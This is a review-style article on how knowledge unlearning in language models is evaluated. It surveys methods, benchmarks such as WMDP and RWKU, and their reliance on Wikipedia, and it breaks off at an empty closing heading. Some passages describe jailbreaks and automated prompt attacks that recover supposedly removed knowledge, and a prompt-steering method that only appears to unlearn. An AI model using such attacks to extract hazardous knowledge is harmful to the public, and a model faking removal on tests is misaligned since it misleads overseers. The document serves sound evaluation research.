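# Evaluating knowledge unlearning in language models beyond Wikipedia-based tests

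## What unlearning is and what a test of it measures

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It also learns facts from that text, including some that people would rather it did not have. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material. Researchers have proposed many ways of doing this, but finding out whether any of them worked is harder. The most widely used tests cover invented authors, particular books and news articles, or hazardous knowledge. Others cover famous people or use facts from Wikidata, a public database tied to Wikipedia. The facts that people want removed are often specialised or rarely mentioned, so a ready-made test may well have no question about them.

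### Why remove knowledge, and why not simply retrain

The oldest motive for unlearning is to remove personal data. Models can reproduce details such as social security numbers from their training text (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Negative Preference Optimization*). Privacy laws in the EU, the US and China now let people demand deletion (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026, *Forget What Comes Next*), but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. The law also treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while the available checks on a model give only probabilistic answers (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*).

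Copyright holders have a similar complaint about models that generate passages from their books. The third motive is hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry that a model could help someone get past the bottlenecks in building a biological weapon. Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal (jailbreaks). A model that lacked the knowledge could not reveal it. Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning works this well, since a model may reconstruct a removed capability from the harmless knowledge that remains. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data. This difference also affects testing, because someone can draw up a fairly complete list of facts about one private person, but nobody has a complete list of what "how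 to build a weapon" contains.

Privacy requests will also tend to concern obscure facts. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) expect people to invoke the right to be forgotten only for documents that are rare in the training data. Their example is a private individual mentioned in only one Wikipedia article. They ask what it would mean for a model to forget a former US president.

The cleanest way to make a model unlearn a text is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. Zhang and colleagues call this the best approach in principle but often intractable in practice, because training a large model is so expensive. A scheme called SISA reduces the retraining by splitting the training data into shards, training a separate sub-model on each and combining the sub-models. A deletion request then requires retraining only the sub-models that saw the data. Lizzo and Heck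 (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, report large speed-ups for image classifiers but judge the scheme rarely practical for modern language models, because it needs a special training pipeline from the start and far more storage. The remaining option is to alter the model after training.

Three terms describe the set-up. The forget set is the facts or texts that unlearning is meant to remove. The retain set is the facts or texts that must survive. The reference model is a model trained without the forget set, and it serves as the standard for success: a well-unlearned model should be hard to tell apart from it. (Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the original model before unlearning, which is nearly the opposite thing. They call the standard the "retrained model".)

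When retraining is too expensive, experimenters can get a reference model by using invented facts. They teach an existing model a batch of made-up biographies by brief further training (fine-tuning), then fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the retain part only. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) treats that second copy as equivalent to retraining from scratch, and *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) scores forgetting by a statistical comparison with such a copy. This method requires fictional facts, so that the model cannot have learned them elsewhere. For real facts that a model learned in its original training, there is usually no reference model, so testers use a target they can work out in advance, such as the 25% that Shkabrii and colleagues take as the mark of success on four-option questions. This standard is cruder because a model that was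 never trained on a fact may still infer it from related ones and beat chance.

### Four methods that recur

Here, $P_\theta(a\mid q)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $a$ after question $q$, and $P_0$ is the same quantity in the original model. The symbols $E_f$ and $E_r$ denote averages over the forget set and the retain set. Each method below adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower a loss $L$.

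Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training raises the log-probability of the correct text, and gradient ascent lowers it:

$$L_{GA} = E_f[\log P_\theta(a\mid q)]$$

This loss has no lower bound, and it keeps pushing the model away from the answer just as hard after the answer is gone. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, show how narrow the margin between too little unlearning and too much can be. They scored answers by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. In one experiment on rarely viewed facts, doubling the step size cut the score on the forget set from 0.94 to 0.02 and the score on the retain set from 0.99 to 0.04. The second run would look successful to anyone who checked only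 the forget set.

Gradient difference adds a term that keeps training the model normally on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L_{GD} = E_f[\log P_\theta(a\mid q)] - \lambda\,E_r[\log P_\theta(a\mid q)]$$

The extra term in gradient difference does not stop it from overshooting. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) rated models on a forgetting scale where a higher number means less remaining knowledge. The reference model, which never saw the data, scored 0.31, while gradient difference scored 0.97. Such a large gap is bad for privacy because it makes the unlearned model easy to tell apart from one that never saw the data.

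Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises the forget-set answer relative to the probability that the original model gave it:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,E_f\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta(a\mid q)}{P_0(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The NPO loss approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so its push to lower the answer's probability fades. With $\beta = 1$, this push starts out as strong as gradient ascent's and falls to about 2% of that by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

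Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answer probabilities alone and works on the numbers inside the network. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the model's internal activations at a chosen layer when it reads text $x$, $h_0(x)$ the original model's, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a scale:

$$L_{RMU} = E_f\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \lambda\,E_r\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

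The first term moves the activations for everything in the forget set towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps those for the retain set where they were. Shkabrii and colleagues explain the effect with an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If the activations for both parents are at the same point, the later layers have nothing to distinguish the parents by, and the model has to answer questions about either parent's job the same way.

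Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO lower the probability of particular answers in a particular wording. A test that repeats that wording therefore measures little more than whether the training ran. Maini and colleagues warn that an algorithm may change the output only for one query and others close to it, and so create "a false promise of unlearning".

### From a sentence to a score

In the florist example, the sentence "her father was a florist and her mother a game developer" contains two facts. A tester first separates them into triples, each of which states one fact as a subject, relation and object: (the author, father's occupation, florist) and (the author, mother's occupation, game developer). The tester then hides the object and turns the rest into a probe, a question or incomplete sentence that tests whether a model holds the fact, such as "What was the author's father's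 occupation?" (A "linear probe" is a different tool, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.) Finally, the tester scores the model's reply by comparing it with the hidden object.

A lot can go wrong in scoring the replies. Borisiuk and colleagues use ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply in the right order. When asked for the atomic number of hassium, which is 108, their model replied "coffee coffee!!!!" after unlearning. That reply scores zero, as would "I don't know" or a confident "107", so a model that unlearning has broken can still get a perfect forgetting score.

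Errors in the other direction are just as easy to make. Shkabrii and colleagues score nine tokens of the florist answer by the share the model predicts correctly. After unlearning, the model misses "florist", "game" and "developer" and gets the other six right, for a score of 0.67. It gets both occupations wrong but still scores two thirds because words like "was" and "a" are easy to guess.

To measure how much this matters, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a set of invented facts and 30 without, then checked how well each type of score separated the two groups. Given one random model from each group, ROUGE ranks them correctly 79% of the time. The truth ratio, which compares the probability of several wrong answers with that of a reworded correct one, does so 95% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so ROUGE, the most familiar score, is only slightly past halfway between chance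 and perfect ranking. The models had just a billion parameters and the facts covered a single set of fictional authors, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

Triples usually share entities with other triples. The two about the author's parents share a subject, and a third triple might connect her to a book, and a fourth the book to a prize. A knowledge graph is a set of triples in which entities are points and relations are the links between them. Unlike a plain list of questions, it shows a tester which retained facts are next to the target, where damage is most likely. Borisiuk and colleagues build separate checks from facts that share a subject or an answer with the forget set. The graph also shows how a model might work out a removed fact from the facts around it.

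### Three meanings of "forgotten"

People use a low score to support three different claims, even when the scoring is sound and the model otherwise works normally.

The weakest claim is that the model does not state the fact when asked directly. A low score supports this claim for the wording the tester used.

A stronger claim is that no prompt, including a reworded question or a jailbreak, can get the model to state the fact. Ordinary question sets provide little evidence for this. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrasing raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. Because the claim covers every possible prompt, a test can refute it but not prove it. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for a prompt to break the model's resistance. It succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but produced only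 gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack on two prompts.

The strongest claim is that the model no longer stores the fact anywhere in its weights. Models often fail to state facts that they still encode, and Li and colleagues state that accuracy on questions does not show whether the knowledge is gone. Testing this claim requires other evidence, such as the model's internal activations or how quickly it relearns the fact with further training. Knowledge that someone can still recover after unlearning, by any method, is called residual knowledge.

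Which claim a developer needs depends on who might try to recover the knowledge. If outsiders can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers, the second claim is probably enough for hazardous knowledge. If the weights are public or customers can fine-tune the model, only the third is enough. A person who has demanded deletion under privacy law presumably wants the third as well. Barez and colleagues also set the third as the standard, since under their definition a system that has forgotten something should neither exhibit nor retain it. Most published scores are evidence about the first claim.

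### Two ways for a test to fail

A test can miss surviving knowledge because it covers too few facts or because it probes each fact too weakly. Both errors make unlearning look better than it is, but they need different fixes. The first requires testing more facts, since paraphrasing a question only tests the same fact again. The second requires questions that are harder to evade, however many facts the test covers.

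The first quantity, coverage, is the share of the facts due for removal that the test has questions on. If a set of documents contains 400 such facts and the test has questions on 50, coverage is 12.5%. The total is hard to establish because somebody has to find all the facts before counting them. Maini and colleagues note that models train on trillions of tokens, and that working out which information needs forgetting is "far from trivial". Li and colleagues make a related criticism of tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests check a few specific routes to harm, so a low score does not guarantee safety across the rest.

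A hypothetical example shows how the two problems interact. Suppose unlearning leaves a random 10% of the facts recoverable, and the tester asks about 50 facts. If probing a recoverable fact always exposes it, the chance that the test finds none is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If a probe exposes a recoverable fact only 30% of the time, that chance rises to $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%.

Low coverage did no harm in that calculation because the 50 facts were a random sample, and a tester can learn a good deal from even a small random sample. Real testers don't choose facts at random. They ask about the ones that were easy to write down, which tend to be famous. If the only facts the model still knows are obscure ones that nobody listed, the test will miss them all, however thoroughly the tester questions the model about the 50 on the test.

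## What existing benchmarks cover and what Wikipedia leaves out

Researchers usually test a new unlearning method on a benchmark, a published set of questions that lets them compare their scores with other people's. Four benchmarks recur in this work. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can forget famous people, TOFU (Maini and colleagues) uses invented authors, *MUSE* (2024) covers news articles and books, and WMDP (Li and colleagues) covers hazardous knowledge. The count for MUSE in the table comes from *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), which compares the benchmarks while testing its own unlearning method.

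| Benchmark | Source of the facts | How the makers chose them | Size | Question format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Jin and colleagues | Wikipedia pages | The 200 famous people with the most page views | 13,131 forget probes and 11,379 neighbour probes | Blanks to fill in, direct questions, adversarial prompts |
| TOFU, Maini and colleagues | Biographies made up by GPT-4 | 200 invented authors, 20 questions on each | 4,000 question-answer pairs | Open questions |
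| *MUSE* | BBC news articles and Harry Potter books | GPT-4 wrote questions from excerpts | 220 forget probes | Short answers copied from the text, passages to continue |
| WMDP, Li and colleagues | Expert knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | Experts worked from descriptions of possible attacks | 3,668 questions | Multiple choice with four options |

WMDP has 3,668 questions, according to the revised version of the paper by Li and colleagues. Of these, 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and the remaining 408 on chemistry. Some papers say it has 4,157 questions, which was its size in the first version.

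RWKU depends on Wikipedia at almost every step. Jin and colleagues took a public ranking of the most famous people of all time, matched the names to Wikipedia pages and kept the 200 people with the most page views. GPT-4 then wrote questions from passages on those pages. To find neighbouring facts, the researchers followed the links on each person's page and filtered the results partly by popularity. They kept only the questions that LLaMA3 8B answered correctly.

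The result is about 66 forget probes per person, but 6,984 of the 13,131 probes are adversarial prompts, such as role-play or reversed questions, which may only test the same facts harder. Unlearned models did reveal more on the adversarial and fill-in-the-blank probes than on plain questions.

TOFU avoids Wikipedia by using fictional authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author from a few attributes, such as birth year, genre, awards and parents' professions. The tester therefore knows every fact the model should forget, and the test can cover all of them. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the usual forget sets as 40, 200 or 400 pairs, with 100 questions about real authors and 117 about world facts to check whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge.

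The drawback is that the model learns these facts in an unusual way, from the exact questions and answers that later appear on the test. Hu and colleagues found that, before unlearning, a model gave an average probability of 0.99 to the right answers about the authors it was supposed to remember. A model is unlikely to learn a fact that well if the fact appears only once or twice among trillions of training tokens.

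Famous people also appear in TOFU's successors. *R-TOFU* (2025) adapts the benchmark for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It first generated reasoning about 200 prominent real authors, then used this material as a guide for producing realistic reasoning about the invented ones. The paper attributes the quality of this material to how visible and well documented the real authors are.

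MUSE is the closest of the four to a real takedown request because it starts from particular documents. GPT-4's instructions for writing the questions included two rules. Common knowledge alone must not be enough to answer the question, which keeps the test on facts from the document. The answer must be the shortest possible phrase copied verbatim from the excerpt, which makes scoring easy but excludes anything that doesn't fit in a phrase, such as the reasons for a decision or a series of steps.

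### From LAMA to the tests of 2026

Testing language models on Wikipedia facts is older than most research on unlearning in these models. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built a set of probes called LAMA to test how well a language model could serve as a database. LAMA turns a triple such as (Dante, born in, Florence) into "Dante was born in ___" and scores a model on how highly it ranks the right word among all the words in a fixed list.

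Three of LAMA's four parts come from Wikipedia or from data matched to it. Google-RE has birthplaces, birth dates and places of death extracted by hand from Wikipedia. T-REx has facts from 41 Wikidata relations, matched by a program to Wikipedia sentences. The third part is small and consists of rewritten questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. The fourth, ConceptNet, is a collection of common-sense statements such as "rocks are solid" and has no link to Wikipedia. According to the counts in *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020), the three Wikipedia parts make up 39,850 of the 52,364 probes, or 76%.

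LAMA also accepts only single-token answers, from a list of about 21,000 tokens that all the tested models share. Petroni and colleagues dropped two of Google-RE's five relations because most of their answers were longer than one token. The same rule would exclude many names of drugs, genes and chemical compounds, since models tend to split unusual words into several tokens.

These choices suited the models of the time. Five of the six that Petroni and colleagues tested were trained on Wikipedia text, two of them exclusively. Questions drawn from Wikipedia were a fair test of how much such a model had retained, but they are a much less complete test of a modern model also trained on textbooks, journals, manuals and forums.

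Wallat and colleagues soon used LAMA to measure forgetting. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, for other tasks, such as ranking search results, and found that it always lost some facts. They suspected that other knowledge had replaced the lost facts, but LAMA had no questions that could test for it.

Efforts to improve LAMA mostly changed the form of its questions rather than their subject matter. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) describes several. One replaced an unclear sentence about Obama's profession with "Obama worked as a ___", on the grounds that a badly worded probe understates a model's knowledge. Of the efforts described, only MedLAMA, a set of biomedical probes, covered a specialist field.

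The unlearning tests of 2026 still draw heavily on Wikipedia. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) test models that handle both images and text. Their benchmark has 15,414 question-answer pairs on 127 widely known entities, in nine types taken from Wikipedia, including animals, buildings, films and corporations. They picked the entities by hand and kept only the pairs that two versions of the LLaVA model both answered correctly.

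In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) try to erase 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. For each concept, the forget set is 300 sentences from related Wikipedia pages, and the retain set is another 300 from across English Wikipedia. They wrote 100 test questions per concept themselves, each in an open and a multiple-choice version.

*PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) uses Wikipedia to study the damage that unlearning does to other knowledge. Su, Shah and Le sorted passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into ten topics, made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and still 2.4-fold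 on passages about different topics. All of these passages came from Wikipedia, so the experiment can't show what happened to the model's knowledge of, say, case law or machine repair.

### Why testers keep choosing Wikipedia

A test of forgetting needs facts that the model already knew. Su and colleagues chose Wikipedia because many developers train on it, and they confirmed that their models had low perplexity on a sample of the passages. Jin and colleagues compared how well three models could reproduce text from different sources. The models did better on pages about the famous people in RWKU than on Wikipedia pages with few readers or on pages too new for the models to have seen.

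Jin and colleagues used this result to justify choosing famous people, but it also measures the bias introduced by that choice. If models reproduce popular pages better than unpopular ones, a test built on popular pages does not represent what models know about the rest of Wikipedia, let alone about material outside it.

A model can also be familiar with a text without knowing the facts in it. To check their perplexity results, Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from their passages. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered only 61.4% of the questions on the forget passages before unlearning and 52.1% after. A tester who assumed that the model knew everything in those passages would have counted nearly 40% of the questions as forgotten before unlearning began.

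Wikipedia also saves a great deal of work that someone with a folder of engineering reports would have to do. According to Petroni and colleagues, to turn ordinary text into a database, software has to find the entities, work out which names and pronouns refer to the same one, link them to known entries and identify the relations between them. Errors at one step carry over to the next. For Wikipedia, Wikidata already has the triples, and the program that matched T-REx's triples to Wikipedia sentences was right 97.8% of the time on a test sample. Wikipedia's links also supply the neighbouring entities.

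Page views then serve as the measure of fame. They are easy to get and fairly sensible for comparing people, but they measure the popularity of a whole page rather than of each fact on it. A very famous person's page can mention a schoolteacher whom hardly anyone else has written about. RWKU could in principle include such a fact, but only if LLaMA3 8B knew it.

A better argument for using famous people is that a person has clearer boundaries as a target than a dangerous ability does, as Jin and colleagues point out. But this argument applies equally to obscure people, whom most privacy requests will concern.

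### What gets left out

Little-known entities are the most obvious omission, and these benchmarks exclude them by design. RWKU uses the 200 people with the most page views, and MLUBench uses only widely known entities. Checking that a model knows the answer also removes facts it recalls unreliably. This check is necessary because unlearning can't be tested on facts the model never learned. But one wrong answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence of ignorance, so the check also excludes facts that the model would have given in reply to a better question. These may well be the rarer facts. Borisiuk and colleagues' experiment on rarely viewed facts shows that testers can seek out such facts.

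The relations are as narrow as the entities. LAMA covers 41 Wikidata relations and three biographical ones from Google-RE. TOFU's questions come from a handful of attributes that any author might have. For MLUBench, Li, Chi and colleagues deliberately wrote one set of questions for each type of entity, so every film gets the same questions, such as who directed it, and none about something true only of that film.

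Much specialist knowledge doesn't fit any standard relation, such as which mistake most often ruins a particular laboratory procedure, or which of two manuals an engineer should follow when they disagree. Such facts are hard to enter in Wikidata, and a program that generates questions from Wikidata can't produce questions about facts that are missing from it.

Procedures and conditional facts are even harder to express as triples, which have no place for a sequence or a condition. For example, one cybersecurity question in WMDP is about canaries, which are values that a program places in memory so that it can detect certain attacks when the values change. On a system whose stack (a working area of memory) grows towards higher addresses, the canary should go after the return address. A test built from triples would have to leave this fact out or record it as (canary, position, after the return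 address), which drops the condition and is wrong for most computers, where the stack grows towards lower addresses.

Wikipedia also leaves out much of the detail in specialist literature. An encyclopaedia article summarises a field, but a removal request may concern a detail from one paper or one company's documents. A tester could still build a fairly specialised test from Wikipedia's many technical articles by ignoring page views and using the articles instead of the database.

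The way these benchmarks are built shows what kinds of facts they omit, but not how many. To estimate the number, someone would have to count how many terms in an independent list, such as a medical vocabulary, have a Wikidata entry. Even that would give only an upper limit on coverage, because an entry for a disease may include its name and category but not its treatment.

### WMDP, the main test outside Wikipedia

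WMDP bases its questions on threat models rather than Wikipedia. Academics and consultants in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry first set out the stages an attacker would have to go through, then wrote questions about the knowledge the attacker would need along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first version cost more than $200,000 to develop, which helps explain why few people have built similar benchmarks for other fields.

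This method has selection effects of its own. A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues ask about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. They also removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then compared two models' scores on the private and public questions. The scores were about the same, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. But both sets came from the same writing process, so the comparison doesn't show that the public questions can stand in for knowledge the experts never thought to ask about.

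Some of the cybersecurity questions don't test stored facts. One asks what a short program will print, which a capable model can work out by following the code, even after a fact has been unlearned. To lower the score on such a question, a method has to damage the model's ability to read code, or at least its ability to respond to this kind of question.

WMDP also uses Wikipedia text in its retain set. The forget set consists of biology papers from the medical research database PubMed and cybersecurity documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues also collected specialist retain sets, but found that their method worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

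Using Wikitext as the retain set can lead unlearning to damage knowledge of nearby subjects. The first version of the paper used a method called CUT, which the revised version replaced with RMU. CUT lowered the biology score of a model called Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, about the level of guessing. The model's average on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on the virology and computer security sections fell sharply. Li and colleagues explain that with Wikitext as the retain set, CUT cannot precisely separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep. Later work often uses the same setup. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's documents as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set.

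A method can even reach a low WMDP score without removing any knowledge from the model. *CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a second, much smaller model to write an instruction that goes before each question and steers the main model away from the target knowledge. With these instructions, Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 63.7% to 24.8% and its cybersecurity score from 45.8% to 26.6%. On RWKU, which the paper scored by how closely the replies resembled the right answers, the figure fell from 63.0 to 6.2. These are excellent results on both benchmarks, but the main model still holds all its original knowledge. Anyone who removes the instruction gets the target knowledge back, which Wang and colleagues point out and count as an advantage.

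### Does the forget corpus contain the answers?

Questions about facts that aren't in the documents a method was given to unlearn don't measure whether it removed the documents' contents. Hu and colleagues checked how often WMDP's questions have this problem. They took the words of seven or more letters from each correct answer, excluded very common ones, and searched the forget documents for any match.

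They found a match for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions but only 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. The difference makes sense because Li and colleagues collected the biology papers that experts had used to write the questions, but for cybersecurity they searched GitHub for documents on the same topics and filtered the results for relevance.

Even a match may mean very little. Hu and colleagues examined the first five cybersecurity questions with a match and found that four of the matches were accidental. A question about Windows passwords matched because the answer contained "special" and a document about attacks on Android phones contained "specially". The canary question matched on "address", which in the document meant the address of a network device. Only the remaining document contained useful information, a command for a hacking tool that closely resembled the command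 in the answer.

From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the documents could have taught the answers to about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. One fifth of 46.1% is about 9%, slightly below their range, and five cases are far too few to support a precise figure. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share of genuine matches could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, which is equivalent to almost none or up to a third of all cybersecurity questions. In fact, they were the first five matches. Nobody made a similar check of the biology matches.

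The search can also miss answers that the documents contain, so the 46.1% that Hu and colleagues treat as an upper bound may be too low. An answer with no word of seven or more letters can't produce a match, even if a document states it outright, and many names of tools and commands are shorter than that. A document might also explain the right answer in different words. The check is good evidence that many cybersecurity questions go beyond the forget documents, but it doesn't establish how many.

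Zephyr-7B starts at 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Suppose the documents contain the answers to 12.5% of them, the model does equally well on those and the rest, and a method removes exactly what is in the documents. The model would then have to guess on 12.5% of the questions, and its score would fall by about 2 points, to 40.7%. If the matches found for 46.1% of the questions were all genuine, the score would fall by about 8 points, to 34.6%, compared with the 18-point drop CUT produced.

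A method that removed exactly the knowledge it was meant to remove would therefore look less successful than one that damaged the model's whole grasp of cybersecurity. Hu and colleagues think this is roughly what happens. Their own method lowers the cybersecurity score by only 3–5 points, while RMU lowers it by far more, which they attribute to RMU disrupting reasoning about the whole field. This explanation suits them because it excuses their method's weak result, and they go on to treat WMDP as outside the method's scope. But the damage that Li and colleagues found in computer security and virology is consistent with it.

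Li and colleagues could fairly reply that the mismatch is intentional. They assume that a developer won't have the test questions, and they want a method that can remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge after seeing only a sample of it. A good method for this purpose should therefore remove knowledge that isn't in the documents it is given, and a drop of 2 points would be a failure. Removing that extra knowledge is a fault when a publisher wants only one book removed, or a company only its internal manuals.

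A single accuracy figure can't show whether unlearning removed the contents of the forget documents or damaged the model's knowledge of the surrounding field. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports that its method scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU, and counts both as improvements. The lower WMDP scores could come from more thorough removal or from more damage. Testers could partly distinguish the two by scoring questions that the forget documents answer separately from those they don't. This would require someone to read the documents and list the facts in them, and keyword matching is a poor substitute.

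## How rare facts are stored, recalled and unlearned

Older evidence suggested that models learn few rare facts, which would leave little for unlearning to remove. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared how often models answered trivia questions correctly with how many relevant documents their training data contained. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of the questions right when there were ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand.

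People who answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them did best on the ones about rare facts, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether the number of relevant documents in the training set affects accuracy. They sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the text) and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on the full set on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two did about equally badly on questions that originally had only a few.

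The document counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the "relevant" documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten may mean three or four documents that state the fact. They also counted documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer. These simpler counts tracked accuracy overall, but not for questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, so how often a person is written about is a poor guide to whether a model knows an obscure fact about them.

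Even an accurate count of how often a fact appears in the training data indicates only how likely a model is to learn it. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining (a model's original training on a large body of text), found that between two checkpoints, models learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times and lost some that appeared more than a thousand times.

### Stored but not recalled

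Kandpal and colleagues scored BLOOM's answers, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model had never stored the fact or that it had stored the fact but failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test designed to distinguish these cases. It has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles.

One of the researchers' examples is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model has encoded (stored) such a fact, they give it the source text up to the point where the answer would appear and ask it to continue. In a second version, they replace the unfinished sentence with a direct question. Both versions resemble the conditions in which the model probably first read the fact. To check recall, they remove the text and ask four questions. Two are differently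 worded questions about where Oasis first played, and two are about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The model answers each question eight times. Let $g(q)$ be the share of correct answers to question $q$, ignoring the few that are too vague to grade. Let $C_f$ be the two tasks with context for fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four questions without it. Then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in C_f$$

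$$f \text{ is known if } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

Calderon and colleagues turn off written reasoning, which they call thinking, whenever they test encoding, because a model could otherwise work out a fact it had not stored.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Calderon and colleagues then compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

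Multiplying these figures gives an estimate for 100 rare facts: Gemini-3-Pro recalls about 60 and fails to recall 40, but it has stored about 35 of those 40. No one had tried to make this model forget anything. A tester who asked these questions after unlearning and counted every failure as a removed fact could be wrong about most of the failures.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded with one success out of two but as recalled only with four out of four. If success on each of the four questions were independent, Gemini-3-Pro would pass any single one for about 89% of the encoded rare facts and 96% of the encoded popular ones, a difference of only 7 points. Questions about the same fact are surely not independent, so the difference on a single question is probably between 7 and 21 points. A test with one direct question per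 fact would therefore miss fewer stored facts than the 35 in 100 above, but it would still miss a larger share of the rare facts than of the popular ones.

Rewording a question doesn't help a model recall rare facts much. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that closely followed the source text and natural rephrasings of them. After unlearning, by contrast, paraphrasing can bring back answers that a method suppressed for only one wording. A model may be unable to recall a rare fact in any ordinary wording even before unlearning begins.

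Thinking does help recall. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded rare facts by 20 points, compared with 11 for popular ones. In models designed to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve stored facts, although they acknowledge that inference could explain part of the pattern. Multiple choice also helps with reversed questions. Models had more trouble naming the band when given the club than naming the club when given the band, but this disadvantage disappeared when the right answer was among the options.

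The way a program picks words from the model's predictions can also hide a rare fact. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points to nucleus sampling, a common setting that keeps only the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 90%, and discards the rest. If the right answer has a probability of 3% and more probable wrong answers already add up to 90%, the model will never give the right answer, however many times a tester asks. A tester who looked at the probability would still see that the model had some trace of the fact.

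Calderon and colleagues measured their high encoding rates in very large models. In the smaller Gemma3 family, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Most unlearning experiments use models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so a failed answer in those experiments is more likely to mean that the model never stored the fact. The gap in encoding between popular and rare facts is also much larger in small models.

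The other limitation is that the facts come from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues chose it partly because developers are likely to include it in training, and they warn that the results may not hold for other sources. Even a fact on a rarely visited page is part of an encyclopaedia that models may have been trained on several times. The 94.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how much a model has stored from, say, a discontinued pump's service manual.

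### How recall differs between fields

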